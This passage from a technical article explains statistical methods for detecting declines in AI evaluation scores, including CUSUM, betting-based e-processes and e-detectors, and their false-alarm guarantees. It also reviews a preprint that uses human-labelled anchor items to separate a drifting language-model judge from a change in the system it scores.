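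A CUSUM can raise an alarm for a lasting gain smaller than its allowance. On the example probe set the allowance is 2.45 points, but a lasting gain of 2 points causes an alarm after about 58 sessions on average, because the gain reduces the amount of noise needed to push the sum over the threshold. To ignore gains of up to 2 points, the evaluator has to raise the baseline from 60 to 62. The average run length then stays at 930 sessions or more for any true level up to 62. However, a gain of 4.9 points is then only 2.9 points above the baseline, so detecting it takes about 27 sessions.

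Heinrichs's own test smooths the scores over time and signals when

|smoothed score − baseline| > tolerance + margin.

The margin grows with the long-run variance and the planned length of monitoring. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period approaches the chosen level as observations become more frequent. This guarantee requires correlation that fades quickly and quality that changes smoothly, although Heinrichs reports that in experiments the test also coped with sudden changes. The test suits daily measurements better than weekly sessions, which supply only about four observations a month.

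### Betting against "no change"

E-processes need neither a standard deviation nor a particular curve. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the score will fall below its baseline. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, each session changes the gambler's wealth as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [ 1 + λ × (baseline − score) ].

The gambler chooses the bet λ before seeing the score. If the expected score given everything seen so far equals the baseline, the bracket has an expected value of 1, so no way of choosing λ from past scores makes a profit on average. With a baseline of 0.6, λ cannot exceed 2.5, because a perfect score would then make the wealth negative.

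Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever reaches a given wealth. In a fair game that starts with one unit, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, the expected wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every session and signal a decline when it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the field, the bound is "quite tight" in practice.

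In the invented scores below, the system's true accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent after session 3. The last column clips scores to between 50 and 70 and uses a larger bet.

| Session | Score | Wealth, λ = 2 | Wealth, λ = 8, clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 57 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 61 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 52 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 49 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 51 | 1.67 | 4.87 |
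| 7 | 47 | 2.10 | 8.76 |
| 8 | 50 | 2.52 | 15.76 |

If the score stays at 50, the smaller bet reaches 20 at session 20 and the larger one reaches it at session 9. An ordinary CUSUM for declines, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, would signal at session 7.

The smaller bet is slow because it must be safe for any score from 0 to 100, although the actual scores vary by only a few points. Clipping narrows the range and allows bets of up to 10. With clipping, the game is fair only if the clipped baseline scores average 60. Symmetric noise meets this condition, but occasional outages pull the average below 60.

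*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that part of this slowness is unavoidable. If the evaluator knows only that scores have limits and a certain mean before the change, then for long run lengths the shortest possible delay is about

log(average run length) / I,

where I measures how much information each new observation gives against every distribution with the old mean. For a fall of 4.9 points on the example probe set, I is about 0.11, so a run length of 930 requires about 60 sessions. A normal curve with a known standard deviation raises I to 0.5 and reduces the delay to about 14 by the same formula. Betting on clipped scores with λ = 8 takes about 25.

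Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, found a similar drawback in his e-process, which monitors whether a model's stated probabilities match how often events occur. On a standard set of simulated data streams, it detected about as many changes as the strongest competing methods but took substantially longer when the change affected only part of the data.

### Restarting the bet

A gambler who bets on a decline for years before one happens will usually have lost most of the money by then, and must win it back before reaching 20. The ordinary CUSUM avoids a similar problem by resetting to zero. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, instead start a new gambler with one unit at every session and add up what all of them hold. Since every gambler makes the same bet, the total M is easy to update:

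M(t) = [ M(t − 1) + 1 ] × [ 1 + λ × (baseline − score) ].

The gambler who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. (A CUSUM version follows the richest gambler instead of the total.)

The gamblers have brought t units into the game by session t, and fair bets do not change the expected total. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000, they must have brought in at least 1,000 units on average by then, so the average run length is at least 1,000 sessions. In the invented example with λ = 8, M is 87 after session 8 and, if the score stays at 50, passes 1,000 at session 13.

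This guarantee is weaker than an e-process's limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, because an e-detector may be certain to give one eventually, as an ordinary CUSUM is. A long average run length does not by itself rule out early false alarms. For example, a rule that signals at either session 1 or session 1,999, with equal probability, also has an average run length of 1,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-detectors cannot behave like this. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first t sessions is at most t/1,000, or 10 percent for the first 100.

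An evaluator who wants to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period can give the gamblers smaller stakes that add up to one unit. For ten years of weekly sessions, about 500 gamblers could each start with 1/500 of a unit. To keep the chance of a false alarm during the decade to at most 10 percent, the evaluator sets the alarm at 10 units. A gambler who starts just after the change then has to multiply the stake by 5,000 instead of 1,000, which lengthens the delay on clipped scores from about 25 sessions to about 32. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use stakes that keep shrinking, so monitoring needs no end date, but the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

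The right bet depends on the size of the change, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors with different bets, which gives another e-detector. They applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using only the points margin of each game and the assumption that no margin exceeds 80. They allowed the team's average margin before the change to be anything up to −1, and aimed to detect a rise above +1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the alarm came in early 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team.

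### When the bet is not fair

A betting-based test assumes that scores are bounded instead of Gaussian, but it still requires the expected value of each score, given the earlier ones, to equal the baseline while the system is unchanged. If earlier scores help predict the next one, a gambler can profit even when the system has not changed, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the false-alarm rate. Xie points out that a monitor of dependent data should look for changes in how each score relates to earlier ones.

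This can easily happen when a test bets separately on each answer. The method is appealing because, with 100 independent answers per session, it would detect a 4.9-point decline in about 14 sessions, as fast as the test based on a normal curve. With λ = 0.2 and a 60 percent chance of a right answer, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.12 and each right one by 0.92, so the expected multiplier is 1.

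Now suppose that a session effect is equally likely to raise or lower the success rate by 1.5 points for all 400 answers in a session. In a bad session the average multiplier is 1.003 per answer, or 3.3 over the session. In a good session it is 0.997 per answer, or 0.3 over the session. These average to 1.8, so the expected wealth grows by 80 percent per session even though the system has not changed. A run of wrong answers early in a session suggests that the session is bad and that more wrong answers will follow.

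More answers make the false-alarm problem worse. With 4,000 answers and a normally distributed session effect of 1.5 points, a test set to have a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm has about an 8 percent chance of raising one in the first session alone.

Betting once per session, on the session's average score, makes the bets fair again if session effects are independent and average zero. The same two sessions would then multiply the wealth by 1.03 and 0.97 at λ = 2. Persistent effects can still cause false alarms. A grader fault that lowers every score by ten points for six weeks multiplies the wealth by 34 at λ = 8, enough to trigger a false alarm in a newly started test. Regular patterns also break the guarantee. If weekend scores are two points lower than weekday scores, betting only on weekends at λ = 8 has an expected gain of about 11 percent per bet.

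A tolerance protects against such effects if they are small. Suppose the evaluator bets that the score will fall below 57 instead of 60. As long as no persistent or periodic effect ever pushes the unchanged system's expected score below 57, the evaluator has no advantage in the bet, however strongly the sessions are correlated. The evaluator has to know a limit for these effects but does not have to model them. But the test loses most of its power to detect declines only slightly larger than three points.

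An error in the baseline has a similar effect. In the earlier 400-item example, the typical error in the estimate after 20 sessions is 0.65 points. If the estimate is too high by that much, the expected wealth at λ = 8 grows by about 5 percent per session. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* compares new data with a fixed calibration set. It proves that the average run length approaches its target as that set grows, and finds good control with as few as 30 examples, but it assumes independent observations. Saha and Ramdas test every possible baseline instead of choosing one, and signal only when the scores contradict them all. Their method needs some sessions before the change, because a system that changed at the start looks the same as one that never changed.

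### Watching the grader

*Who Drifted*, the paper that measured false alarms from a rolling test, used e-processes to distinguish a change in a language model judge from a change in the system it scores. The judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled items, which the author, Yitao Li, calls anchors. An e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on these items, and only a change in the judge can shift that gap.

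The experiments used two sets of human ratings, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 positions, with any change at position 300. At every fifth position, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors, drawn at random. The change was a switch to a newer, slightly more lenient judge model, a stricter prompt, or an artificial shift that Li applied to the judge's scores. The table compares three tests on the same anchor scores. Each cell gives the result for answers first, then summaries.

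| Test | False alarms, no change | Newer model detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test at 5 percent | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley test | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The rolling test raised an alarm in every stream that contained a change. Its detection rates are below 100 percent only because some alarms came before the change and did not count. Li calibrated the Page-Hinkley test, the relative of the CUSUM that AI Stupid Level uses, to a 10 percent false-alarm rate on 60 separate unchanged streams. On the answers, it detected the newer model no more often than it gave false alarms. A different tolerance setting might have helped it detect such a small shift. The e-process needed no calibration streams,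 but it typically took about 500 positions, or 100 anchor checks, to detect the newer model.

Anchor checks also have to be frequent enough. With 50 anchors and a check at every twentieth position, the e-process detected the newer model in only 7 percent of runs. Infrequent checks can also cause the monitor to flag the system when the judge has changed, because a harsher judge makes the system appear to get worse. When Li shifted the judge's scores down, the monitor with infrequent checks wrongly flagged the system in 48 of 60 runs on the answers. With 200 anchors and a check at every fifth position, it did so in none of the runs on the answers and in 5 of 60 on the summaries.

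*Who Drifted* is a single-author preprint, and its streams are partly simulated: two of the judge changes are real, but Li chose when they happened and assembled the streams from existing data sets. The measured false-alarm rate of 3 percent comes from 60 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 percent. The baseline has no error because Li calculates it from the original judge's stored scores on all 200 anchors. A live judge may score the same anchor differently from one run to the next, so its baseline would be an estimate. Drawing anchors at random also keeps the bets fair while the judge is unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence against repeated 5 percent tests, but it does not test how e-processes cope with errors shared within a session.
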